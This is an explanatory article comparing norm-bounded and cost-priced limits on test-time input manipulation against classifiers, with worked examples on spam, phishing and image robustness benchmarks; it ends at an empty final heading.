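# Changing inputs at test time under a feature-change budget, and how this relates to adversarial examples

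## Changing an input after a model is deployed

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, card payments into fraudulent and honest ones, or loan applications into those a bank should grant and those it should refuse. Most classifiers are now built with machine learning. Developers gather past cases whose right answer they know, and a training algorithm fits a rule, called the model, to those cases. If the model does well on cases held back from training, its owner deploys it, which means using it on new inputs from outside.

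People who send inputs to a deployed model often care about its output, and some of them change the input to get a more favorable one. A spammer adds harmless words to a message, a fraudster pays from a different phone, and a loan applicant moves money between accounts in the week before applying. The model itself does not change. To judge whether a model can withstand such changes, a researcher has to assume some limit on them, because almost any classifier fails if the sender can replace the input with a completely different one. Researchers disagree about what that limit should measure.

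### Features, scores and thresholds

A phishing detector identifies fake websites that steal passwords by examining a site's features, a list of numbers and categories that other software computes from the site. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, used a public collection of 11,055 websites with 30 features each, including the age of the domain name and the state of the security certificate. Every feature takes the value −1 (typical of phishing), 0 (neutral) or +1 (typical of a legitimate site). Feature space is the set of possible feature lists, and problem space is the set of real objects they describe, such as web pages, emails or programs. An attacker works in problem space, by editing the page or buying an older domain, and the features change as a result.

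The model computes a score from the features and compares that score with a threshold. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) write the score of an input x as f(x), a number between 0 and 1, and the classifier puts x in the positive class when f(x) is above 1/2. The simplest case is the linear classifier that Lowd and Meek (2005) studied for spam filtering in *Adversarial Learning*. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the products and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold T.

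To get past such a detector, the attacker needs to push the score across the threshold. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, dating from 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues point out that the defender can stop an attack that barely crosses it by moving the threshold slightly, so a careful attacker uses any changes the budget still allows to push the score further.

### Evasion and poisoning

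*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen. In a poisoning attack, someone interferes with training so that the resulting model makes errors, for instance by slipping false examples into the training data. A spammer might try this by sending thousands of odd messages in the hope that they will be included in the filter's next round of training. In an evasion attack, the only kind covered here, someone changes an input to a trained and deployed model to get the output they want, as when a spammer pads a message with innocent words to get it past the filter. Some attacks need both, such as backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later puts the same pattern into an input to trigger the error.

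An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it. Terms such as "attacker" poorly describe some of the people involved. Kireev and colleagues mention that adversarial examples can also offer redress to people harmed by a classifier, for example one that invades their privacy.

Evasion also happens outside laboratories. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020 the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks it ran for US state workforce agencies. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed images of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits. Their taxonomy also describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked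 or blurred images rather than using mathematical optimisation, which shows that real attackers may settle for crude changes that anyone could see. The rate of successful evasion can't be calculated from this count, because the samples exclude pages that the detector confidently let through.

### What the attacker may know

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the fitted parameters. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers study the case mainly to find out how a model performs against the strongest possible attacker. A grey-box attacker knows only part of the system, perhaps the features and the type of model but not the fitted parameters. The attacker can collect similar data, train a substitute model, develop an attack on it and then try that attack on the real target. This can work because different models trained for the same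 task often have similar boundaries between the classes.

Black-box attackers can only send inputs and see the model's output, which may be a full score or only a label. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, lists rate limits and detection systems among the obstacles to sending that many.

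The term "black-box" also overstates the attacker's ignorance, because an attack can't succeed without at least a rough idea of what kind of features the system uses. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, give the example of a malware detector that records what a program does while it runs. Padding the program with code that never executes changes nothing that the detector measures.

### Size and price

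Write x for the original list of features and x' for the altered one. If all the features are numbers, the difference x' − x records how far each of them moved, and a norm turns that record into a single size. The general formula, for a difference v with n entries, is

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Four versions matter here. Suppose an attacker raises one feature by 3, lowers another by 4 and leaves a third unchanged, so v = (3, −4, 0).

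- The l0 norm counts the features that changed, here 2. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling every change leaves it the same, but the name has stuck.)
- The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes, here 3 + 4 = 7.
- The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, here √(9 + 16) = 5.
- The l-infinity norm is the largest single change, here 4. It puts no limit on how many features move.

A norm-bounded perturbation is a change whose size stays below a fixed radius, usually written ε (epsilon). For images, where every feature is the brightness of a pixel, Carlini and Wagner (2016) use norms as reasonable approximations of how different two pictures look to a person, though they acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no norm is perfect.

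In a table of mixed features, the meaning of "size" is much less clear. Kireev and colleagues give the example of a fraud detector with two features, the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. It is unclear whether a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, should count as imperceptible. Size also depends on units under l1, l2 and l-infinity, so recording income in thousands of dollars rather than in dollars shrinks every change to it a thousandfold. The l0 size doesn't depend on units, but it also doesn't reflect what a change means. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that switching a loan applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" has an l0 size of just 1, though the bank would probably be right to change its decision.

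The alternative is to use a cost function c(x, x'), which measures what it costs someone to turn x into x'. Kireev and colleagues require only that the cost is never negative and that it is zero exactly when nothing changes. It may be in dollars, hours or any other unit that constrains the attacker, and it need not be the same in both directions. Allagan and colleagues, for instance, assign a cost of one to an edit that a phishing operator can make within a day and four to one that takes weeks of building up traffic or reputation. They rule out edits that make a site look more suspicious by giving them infinite cost. Often the total is a sum of separate costs for each feature, as in *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), an early paper on spam.

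The most that the changer can or will spend on one input is the manipulation budget, B. The two limits then look almost alike:

| Limit on size | Limit on spending |
|---|---|
| ‖x' − x‖ₚ ≤ ε | c(x, x') ≤ B |

A limit on the norm of a change is a special case of a limit on its cost, because a researcher can choose a norm as the cost function. Biggio and colleagues wrote their limit as a maximum distance and added that the distance should reflect the attacker's effort or cost. The disagreement is over whether a norm measures that effort or cost realistically.

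The limit also serves a different purpose. In image work, researchers keep ε small to ensure that the right answer has not changed, so that a new output from the model must be a mistake. Kireev and colleagues drop that requirement. They count a change as a threat if a fraudster can afford it and it gets the payment through, however little the new payment resembles the old one.

The feasible set, F(x), contains every altered input that the changer could make from x, before any budget applies. Biggio and colleagues give the example of malicious PDF files, where an attacker can add content but cannot practically remove any. Allagan and colleagues use "feasible action set" more narrowly, for only the altered inputs within the budget.

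Put these together and one gets the minimal evasion cost, the price of the cheapest change that gets an input past the classifier:

minimal evasion cost of x = the smallest c(x, x') over all x' in F(x) that the model lets through

If no feasible input evades the model, the minimal evasion cost is infinite. Papers use various names for this quantity; Lowd and Meek called theirs the "minimal adversarial cost". An attacker with budget B can succeed only if the minimal evasion cost is at most B, and must still find a change that works. Allagan and colleagues point out that an attacker with few queries may miss the lowest-cost change. The minimal evasion cost is therefore a lower bound, and some attackers will make changes that exceed it.

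### A detector with three features

The size of a change to an input can differ greatly from its price, as a small example shows. A detector has three features, a, b and c, each either 1 (on) or 0 (off), and it flags an input when a + 2b + 3c is at least 4. The attacker's input has all three features on, so its score is 6. Switching off a costs $1, b costs $4 and c costs $10, and switching off more than one costs the sum of their prices. There are eight possible inputs, listed here from cheapest to most expensive.

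| Switched off | Score | Flagged? | Features changed (l0) | l-infinity size | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | yes | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| a | 5 | yes | 1 | 1 | $1 |
| b | 4 | yes | 1 | 1 | $4 |
| a and b | 3 | no | 2 | 1 | $5 |
| c | 3 | no | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| a and c | 2 | no | 2 | 1 | $11 |
| b and c | 1 | no | 2 | 1 | $14 |
| a, b and c | 0 | no | 3 | 1 | $15 |

The attack with the fewest changes switches off only c and costs $10, but the cheapest attack switches off a and b and costs $5. An attacker who has to pay for the changes will choose the cheapest attack, and can find it by going down the table in order of price and stopping at the first input that the detector lets through. The minimal evasion cost is therefore $5.

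The other norms do not help. When features are only 0 or 1, the l1 size equals the number of changes and the l2 size is the square root of that number, so both rank the attacks just as l0 does. The l-infinity norm cannot rank them, because all eight inputs lie within radius 1 of the original and any smaller radius contains only the original.

A defender who counts changes instead of measuring their cost can also misjudge whether a defense has helped. If the defender makes c impossible to switch off, the smallest number of changes that beats the detector rises from one to two, but the attacker still pays $5. If the defender instead leaves c alone and raises the price of switching off a from $1 to $7, a and b together cost $11, so the cheapest attack is to switch off c for $10. This doubles the attacker's cost, although the smallest number of changes is still one.

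One could repair the ranking by weighting the l1 norm, counting a change to a once, a change to b four times and a change to c ten times. Lowd and Meek used a cost function of this form. But someone then has to determine how much a change to each feature should count.

Finally, whether anyone attacks depends on what success is worth. If getting past the detector brings in $4 and the cheapest way to do it costs $5, nobody attacks. Measured by the number of changes, the model is still fragile, because a single change can defeat it.

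Researchers have taken four approaches to setting the limit. Some limit the size of the change and keep x' within a fixed norm of x, as is usual for images. Others assign a cost to each change and give the attacker a budget, an approach that began with spam filters and has returned in work on fraud. A third group argues that neither limit means much until inputs that nobody could produce are excluded. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, still find that norm-limited attacks on tabular data frequently break the rules that real records obey. The fourth approach comes from strategic classification, the study of learning when people change their own features, at a cost, to get the decision they want. Researchers in this field model what the person wants, so how far the input moves depends on what the decision is worth to that person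 and what each change costs.

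## The case for bounding the size of the change

Researchers who limit the size of a change mostly work on images. They want an exact test that works on any model, and their case doesn't depend on real attackers using a norm to measure their changes. If a barely visible change to a photograph of a dog makes a classifier output "truck", the classifier is wrong, regardless of who made the change or how much effort it took.

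### How the limit came to be a small distance

Early researchers on spam filters looked for the smallest change that would get a message through. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues instead set a maximum distance and searched within it by following the slope of the detector's score. That same year, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that accurate image classifiers changed their answers after alterations too slight for a person to notice. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023), a defense of norm-based research, says that the maximum distance was originally kept small to make the change imperceptible.

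Ian Goodfellow and colleagues followed in 2014 with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step. It uses the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is for a given input. Training lowers the loss, and an attacker tries to raise it. The gradient g has one entry per feature, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that feature increases. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, write the attack as

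x' = x + ε · sign(g)

Each feature with a positive entry in the gradient g goes up by ε, and each with a negative entry goes down by ε. If the loss were linear near x, this would raise it by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). A color photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three for each pixel, so thousands of tiny effects can add up to a large change in the output even when the change to the photograph is too small to see.

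Kireev and colleagues point out that after these results, researchers largely replaced the older cost-based formulation with norms and other mathematical distances.

### Training against the worst change

Aleksander Madry and colleagues turned the attack into a training method. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss on the training inputs. Their objective, here in the notation of the previous section, is to find the model with the lowest average loss after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each input:

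minimize over f: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖x' − x‖ₚ ≤ ε of loss(f(x'), y) ]

Here y is the right answer for x. *Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) describes this as a zero-sum game, in which the model's owner loses whatever the attacker gains.

Nobody can usually compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by repeating three operations. For an l-infinity limit they are:

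1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered input.
2. Move every feature by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a feature is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the nearest value within ε. This is the projection. Pixels must also stay within the valid range of brightness.

Take an input with two features, (0.50, 0.20), a radius of 0.10 and a step of 0.06. Suppose the gradient is (2, −5). The first step raises the first feature and lowers the second, giving (0.56, 0.14), which is within the radius. If the gradient keeps the same signs, the next step gives (0.62, 0.08). Both features have now moved by 0.12, so the projection brings them back to (0.60, 0.10). The attacker then computes a new gradient there. If one of its signs has flipped, the next step moves that feature back toward its original value, which a single-step attack cannot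 do.

The attack's settings can greatly affect the measured accuracy. On a set of phishing URLs, Rajhans and Khawarev averaged a neural network's accuracy over radii from 0 to 0.30 and got 0.725 under PGD but only 0.610 under the single-step attack, which should be weaker. They traced the anomaly to PGD's step size. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.10, so PGD could not use the full allowance at larger radii.

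For each batch of examples, adversarial training runs the PGD attack on the current model, then updates the model to lower the loss on the altered inputs. With ten attack steps, each update takes roughly eleven gradient computations instead of one.

The method carries over to other limits if there is a way to project onto them. For l2, one shrinks the whole change until its length is ε. For l0, one keeps the k largest changes and undoes the rest. Kireev and colleagues project onto a weighted l1 ball when the budget is in money. (A ball, in this sense, is the set of all inputs within a given radius of the original.)

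### What researchers gain from a norm

A program can compute the norm of a change from the original and altered features alone, so nobody has to study the attacker to find out, for example, what a new phone costs a fraudster or how long a domain takes to gain a reputation. Someone still has to choose the norm and the radius, however, and Kireev and colleagues observe that choosing an acceptable radius also takes domain knowledge. For photographs, people can judge the radius by looking at the altered picture, but a table of loan applications allows no comparable visual check.

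Norms also make claims about a defense testable. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a stated limit on the attacker, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. With a stated norm and radius, a successful change within that radius refutes the claim, and a larger one doesn't.

Bounding the size of the change helps with proofs as well as attacks. A model is locally robust at x if its output is the same for every x' within radius ε of x. This is easy to check for a linear classifier, because changing each feature by at most ε shifts the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With weights 1, 2 and 3 and a radius of 0.1, the largest possible shift is 0.6, so no allowed change can alter the classification of an input whose score is more than 0.6 from the threshold. Proofs for neural networks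 are much harder, but they start from the same definition, and some also cover l0 limits.

The most ambitious argument is that any trustworthy model should have norm robustness. Carlini and colleagues concede that a model can pass the norm test and still fail against realistic attackers, but they hold that a model that fails the test will almost certainly fail against those attackers too. Mangal and colleagues likewise call norm robustness a minimal requirement for using a model where security is critical.

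This inference depends on what an attacker can reach. Someone who can edit every pixel of an image can produce every picture in the ball, and so could cause any failure inside it. With tabular data, the ball may contain few possible inputs. In the phishing data of Allagan and colleagues, for example, where each feature is −1, 0 or +1, an l-infinity ball of radius 0.5 contains no possible website except the original. A model could be wrong everywhere else in that ball without helping an attacker. The argument is therefore strong when an attacker controls the whole image, but weak when much of the ball consists of inputs nobody could make.

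### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

The norm-based approach's greatest strength is that its results are easy to compare. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, with an l-infinity radius of 8/255, which means that no color value may change by more than 8 steps on its scale from 0 to 255. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists each model's robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Its standard attack is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four methods.

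| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Highest-ranked entry, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 model used 300 million extra synthetic images in training. When *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026, the newest models on it still dated from 2024. The 98 models on this test had a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%.

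Bunzel also calculated how much accuracy models lose on unaltered images when they are made robust. The ten most robust models average 93.65% on these images, 5.85 percentage points below the best model without adversarial training. Across nearly all the models on this test, accuracy averages 7.59 points lower than that of a standard model with the same or a similar design. An owner who expects few attacks would still get this lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

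Measured robust accuracy is also only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since a better attack may succeed on images where AutoAttack failed. One entry, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a stronger attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defenses whose developers had already tried to test them with attacks tailored to each design.

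That record is a reason for caution about a higher figure from November 2026. Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, report 76.11% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same radius, and 82.31% accuracy on unaltered images. Their system adds new random noise to the input at every prediction, which makes the gradient hard for an attacker to estimate. They tested it with a reduced version of AutoAttack, and RobustBench does not accept defenses that rely on randomness, so the result doesn't belong in the same ranking. When they switched the noise off at prediction time, in a version without the final image filter, robust accuracy dropped to 37.38%, below the 46.99% of a model with ordinary adversarial training.

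Even a fair ranking applies only at the radius ε where it was measured. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that the order of two models can change when ε is slightly larger or smaller. Of 22 papers on robustness at three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for a single radius.

### Counting changed pixels

An l0 limit caps the number of features that change but not the size of each change. Carlini and colleagues suggest it for tasks with binary features, where an l-infinity radius makes little sense.

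Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published an early attack of this kind in 2016. It ranks features in a "saliency map" by how much changing each one would raise the score of the attacker's target class and lower the scores of the others. The attacker changes the top-ranked features, recomputes the map, and repeats this until the model misclassifies the input or the budget runs out. Choosing features round by round can miss a smaller set that would work if changed together. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

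Counting causes trouble for gradient methods too. The count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a feature moves at all, so it has no useful slope. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace it with a smooth approximation, in which a change of v to one feature contributes

v² / (v² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 then counts as 0.996, and a change of 0.01 counts as about 0.09. Gradient descent can lower the sum of these values, and after each step the algorithm sets any change below a threshold back to zero.

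*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) describes an attack that relies less on the gradient. It keeps a set of k changed pixels and repeatedly swaps some for others. The gradient guides the choice of pixels and sets each new one to an extreme color, but the program keeps a swap only if it brings the model closer to an error. This check matters because a gradient describes only small changes, and completely replacing a pixel's color is a large one. On nine models with norm-based training, the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.28. Accepting every swap without checking let 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points more of the CIFAR-10 images withstand the attack.

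The attack left these accuracies on CIFAR-10, where each image has 1,024 pixels:

| How the model was trained | Pixels changed | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5 | 6.0% |
| Ordinary training | 10 | 0.1% |
| Against l-infinity changes | 20 | 4.6% |
| Against changes to few pixels (sAT) | 20 | 34.8% |
| Against changes to few pixels (sTRADES) | 20 | 58.0% |

The model in the third row has a robust accuracy of 58.50% on RobustBench's l-infinity test. Changing twenty pixels, about 2% of the picture, reduces its accuracy to almost zero, so robustness under one norm can be a poor predictor of robustness under another. Training against few-pixel changes helps. For the last model in the table, the better of two earlier gradient-based attacks left its accuracy at 80.5%, so a tester who used only that attack would have overstated the model's robustness by more than 22 points.

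This kind of training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, smoothing the loss raised accuracy under ten-pixel attacks from 50.2% to 55.3%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 70.9% to 63.8%.

Papers differ even in what they count. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts pixels, while Cinà and colleagues count the 3,072 color values. An l0 size of 20 can therefore mean 20 pixels replaced outright under the first count, or changes to as few as 7 pixels under the second.

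One advantage of l0 for tabular data is that it handles categories as easily as numbers. But it doesn't measure how far each feature moves, so raising a payment from $200 to $201 counts the same as raising it to $2,000. It also doesn't account for some features being harder to change than others, as the three-feature detector showed, or for changes being harder in one direction. For example, a loan applicant can spend savings in an afternoon but may need years to build them up.

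### Which attacker has to stay within a small norm?

Many early papers on defenses presented small perturbations as a serious security danger. Justin Gilmer and colleagues objected in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), asking researchers either to describe a realistic attacker who has to keep the change small or to give another reason, probably unrelated to security, for studying small changes. Such attackers are hard to find among the real cases. The people who wore masks to fool ID.me's face checks and the phishers who cropped and blurred images had no reason to keep their changes imperceptible.

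Mangal and colleagues describe the complaint that a norm limit makes the attacker too weak, because real attackers can make large changes, and also too strong, because it gives the attacker complete control over every value in the input. One of their replies is that researchers would ideally preserve semantic similarity, but nobody can write it down as a formula, whereas a norm can be computed.

Carlini and colleagues accept that the norm limit is "highly limited" as a description of attackers, but their other reasons for testing against an adversary don't depend on a realistic attacker. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas a deliberate search for the worst case may find it. They also treat robustness as a measure of how far machines are from human perception, since small changes that barely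 affect people can make a very accurate classifier do no better than guessing. These are good reasons to run the test, but they don't support a claim that a fraud detector is secure because it passed.

Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld raise a different objection, that the min-max objective assumes an attacker who benefits from any error. They say that preparing for such an attacker is sound but more demanding than necessary if real attackers want only certain errors. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 93.1% to 79.8%.

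### When the right answer changes too

The norm test assumes that a small change leaves the true class the same. This assumption fails if the radius is too large. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an l-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around any picture includes a uniform grey image, so a model that gives the same answer throughout the ball around a picture of a dog must also label the grey image a dog. Under l0, which counts changed pixels, changing a short bar of pixels can turn a handwritten 1 into a 7.

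Tramèr and other colleagues showed in 2020, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, that this happens with real models. They altered images within the radius that a defense covered, so that people saw a different class while the model kept its original answer. Some of these models came with a correct proof that their answer would not change, even though that answer was now wrong. They also found that defenses against ordinary adversarial examples made this opposite kind of error worse.

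Mangal and colleagues argue that robustness and accuracy need not conflict if examples with different labels lie far enough apart, an assumption they consider realistic. This suggests choosing a radius small enough that no ball around an example reaches into another class. That works for many photographs, but choosing the radius requires knowledge of the classes, which using a norm was supposed to make unnecessary. It can also fail on tabular data, where changing a single entry, such as a loan applicant's job status, may change the right decision, and one entry is the smallest change an l0 limit can allow.

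## The case for pricing each change: spam filters

Researchers priced individual changes to an input before they began bounding changes with norms. When Dalvi and colleagues published their model of spam in 2004, the standard filter was naive Bayes, which scores a message by how often each of its words appears in past spam and in past legitimate mail. Spammers had learned to evade it by adding innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Filter owners responded by rebuilding their filters by hand, and spammers then found new tricks.

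Dalvi and colleagues wanted to automate the owner's side of this contest, so they had to predict how a spammer would alter a given message. A limit on size isn't enough to do this, because it treats every change within the limit as equally available. Pricing each change makes the prediction possible, because a spammer gains nothing from delivering an advertisement that the rewriting has ruined. A sensible spammer therefore picks the change with the lowest price among those that would work.

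### Prices and payoffs

The model is a game between the owner of a filter and a spammer. Changing feature i from xᵢ to xᵢ' costs the spammer Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ'), and the total cost of changing a message from x to x', W(x, x'), is the sum of these costs.

Each player also has a utility, a number that expresses how good an outcome is for that player. U_A(−, +) is what the spammer gets when the filter labels a spam message (+) as legitimate (−), and U_A(+, +) is what the spammer gets when the filter catches it. The spammer chooses changes that maximize the average of

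U_A(filter's label, true class) − W(x, x')

The owner's utility, U_C, rewards correct labels and penalizes mistakes, with a much heavier penalty for blocking a legitimate message than for letting spam through. Unlike the min-max objective behind adversarial training, the game isn't zero-sum. For example, money the spammer spends on a disguise doesn't go to the owner.

### The cheapest disguise is a knapsack problem

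For each feature, naive Bayes compares how often the feature's value occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and takes the logarithm of the ratio:

LO(xᵢ) = log [ P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate) ]

The filter adds these values, plus a constant for the overall share of spam, and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold that depends on the owner's utilities. The excess over the threshold is the gap, which the spammer has to close. Every possible change has a price and lowers (or raises) the score by a known amount. Let δ(i, v) be 1 if the spammer changes feature i to the value v, and 0 otherwise. The cheapest disguise is then the solution to an integer program:

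minimize the sum of Wᵢ(xᵢ, v) · δ(i, v)

subject to: the sum of [LO(xᵢ) − LO(v)] · δ(i, v) ≥ gap(x), with at most one new value per feature

This is a form of the knapsack problem, and it is NP-hard. In the classic version, a hiker packs the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. The spammer instead looks for the set of changes with the lowest total cost whose combined effect reaches a target.

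If all changes cost the same, the spammer can make the most effective ones first. When prices differ, that method may not find the cheapest set of changes, and choosing the changes that remove the most points per dollar may not either. The three-feature detector from the first section flags a total of 4 or more, so an input that scores 6 has to lose 3 points. Switching off a removes 1 point for $1, b removes 2 points for $4, and c removes 3 points. Suppose c cost $4.50 instead of $10. An attacker who always took the most points per dollar would switch off a and then c, for $5.50, although c alone would have been enough.

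Dalvi and colleagues solve the problem with dynamic programming, which builds the answer from smaller problems and stores each result for reuse. Their algorithm rounds the score reductions to whole units. It then computes the lowest price of reducing the score by w units using only the first i features, for every w up to the gap. With c back at its original price of $10, the results are:

| Features available | Reduce by 1 | Reduce by 2 | Reduce by 3 |
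|---|---|---|---|
| a | $1 | impossible | impossible |
| a and b | $1 | $4 | $5 |
| a, b and c | $1 | $4 | $5 |

The algorithm gets the $5 in the second row by comparing two options. Without b, a reduction of 3 is impossible. With b, the attacker pays $4 for 2 points and needs 1 more, which costs $1 according to the row above. Adding c in the third row doesn't help, since c alone costs $10. The running time is proportional to the gap, in rounded units, times the total number of feature values. Finer rounding gives a more exact answer but takes longer.

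The spammer then compares the price of the cheapest disguise with the gain from getting through:

disguise the message only if W(x, x') < U_A(−, +) − U_A(+, +)

The manipulation budget therefore equals the value of success, and the researcher no longer picks it separately. This also lets the program skip many searches. If getting through is worth $2 and the attacker has to remove 3 points, a profitable disguise must remove more than 1.5 points per dollar. The best available change, switching off feature *a*, removes only 1 point per dollar, so no combination of changes would be profitable.

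### A filter that allows for disguises

An ordinary naive Bayes filter estimates how likely a spammer would be to write the message it receives. Dalvi and colleagues replace this with the probability that a spammer would send that message after disguising it:

P_A(x' | spam) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would turn into x'

The sum includes x' itself if the spammer would have left it unchanged, either because it already gets past the ordinary filter or because no disguise is worth its cost.

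Suppose half of all mail is spam and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Legitimate senders write a message x' with probability 0.002, and spammers write it with probability 0.0005, so the ordinary filter lets it through. But x' is the cheapest disguise for three other spam messages, each with probability 0.001. The chance that a spammer sends x' is therefore 0.0005 + 0.003 = 0.0035, which is higher than 0.002, so the new filter flags it.

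The same reasoning can clear a legitimate message. If the ordinary filter would flag x' but a spammer could easily have disguised it, a spammer would have done so. The lack of disguise therefore suggests that an honest person wrote it.

Checking every possible original would take far too long, but a theorem in the paper narrows the search. If x' is the cheapest disguise for some spam message, it is also the cheapest disguise for any message partway between the two. The program can therefore start with messages that differ from x' in one feature, keep the differences for which x' is the cheapest disguise, and combine only those. The proof requires prices that satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning a direct change never costs more than going through an intermediate value.

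Dalvi and colleagues tested the filter on Ling-Spam, a collection of 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The simulated spammer's score rose by 20 for each spam message that got through and fell by 1 for each added word or synonym. In another version, it fell by 0.1 for each added character instead. The filter owner's score rose by 1 for each correct label, and fell by 1 for each missed spam message and by 10 for each blocked legitimate one.

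| Spammer's changes | Spam missed by ordinary filter | Spam missed by adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Up to 20 added words | 481 | 93 |
| Up to 200 added characters | 477 | 94 |
| Up to 20 synonym swaps | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words was enough to get every spam message past the ordinary filter. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones, while the ordinary filter missed 94 even without an attack and blocked two legitimate messages. Swapping in synonyms got fewer spam messages past the ordinary filter than adding words did, but it hurt the adversary-aware filter more. These are best-case results for the defense, because the simulated spammer faced the same prices and used the same strategy that the filter was designed for.

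### What each side has to know

The model assumes that both players know everything about each other, including prices, utilities and the fitted filter. It also assumes that the spammer believes the filter is still the ordinary one. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) calls these assumptions unrealistic. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) points out that the analysis covers only the first two moves of the game, in which the spammer responds to the ordinary filter and the owner responds to the spammer. A spammer who discovered the new filter would look for a different disguise, and the results on Ling-Spam don't measure how well that would work.

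Dalvi and colleagues also tried a longer game in which the spammer could only add words. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's labels and attacked that model. The owner's utility kept alternating between two values. For example, suppose "meeting" is a strong sign of legitimate mail. Spammers add it to their messages, so in the next round it is common in spam and no longer helps them. They stop using it, so it becomes rare in spam and is worth adding again in the round after that.

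A stable outcome would be a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by switching alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one always exists if every change either costs one unit or is impossible, but they did not settle the general case. The number of possible filters is doubly exponential in the number of features, so a direct search is infeasible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) later gave an efficient algorithm that finds every equilibrium of a related game, in which the attacker weighs the benefit of an attack against the penalty for being detected.

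The assumption of full knowledge is easier to relax. In *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) let the owner be unsure of the spammer's gains, costs and expectation of being caught. The owner sets a range of plausible values for each. A program then draws many imaginary spammers from these ranges, finds the best change for each, and counts how often each change comes up. The earlier filter either included a possible original in its sum or left it out, but this one gives each original a weight between 0 and 1 based on that count.

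They tested this on 4,601 emails described by 54 words, with a spammer who could insert at most one word. When the owner correctly guessed the spammer's expectation of being caught, the new filter did about as well as one that treated the guess as certain. When the guess was far off, the new filter did better, and its accuracy stayed above 87% at every setting they tried. So an owner can tolerate some error about the spammer. The test was small, though, and the number of possible original emails rises steeply as the spammer inserts more words.

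### An attacker who can only send test messages

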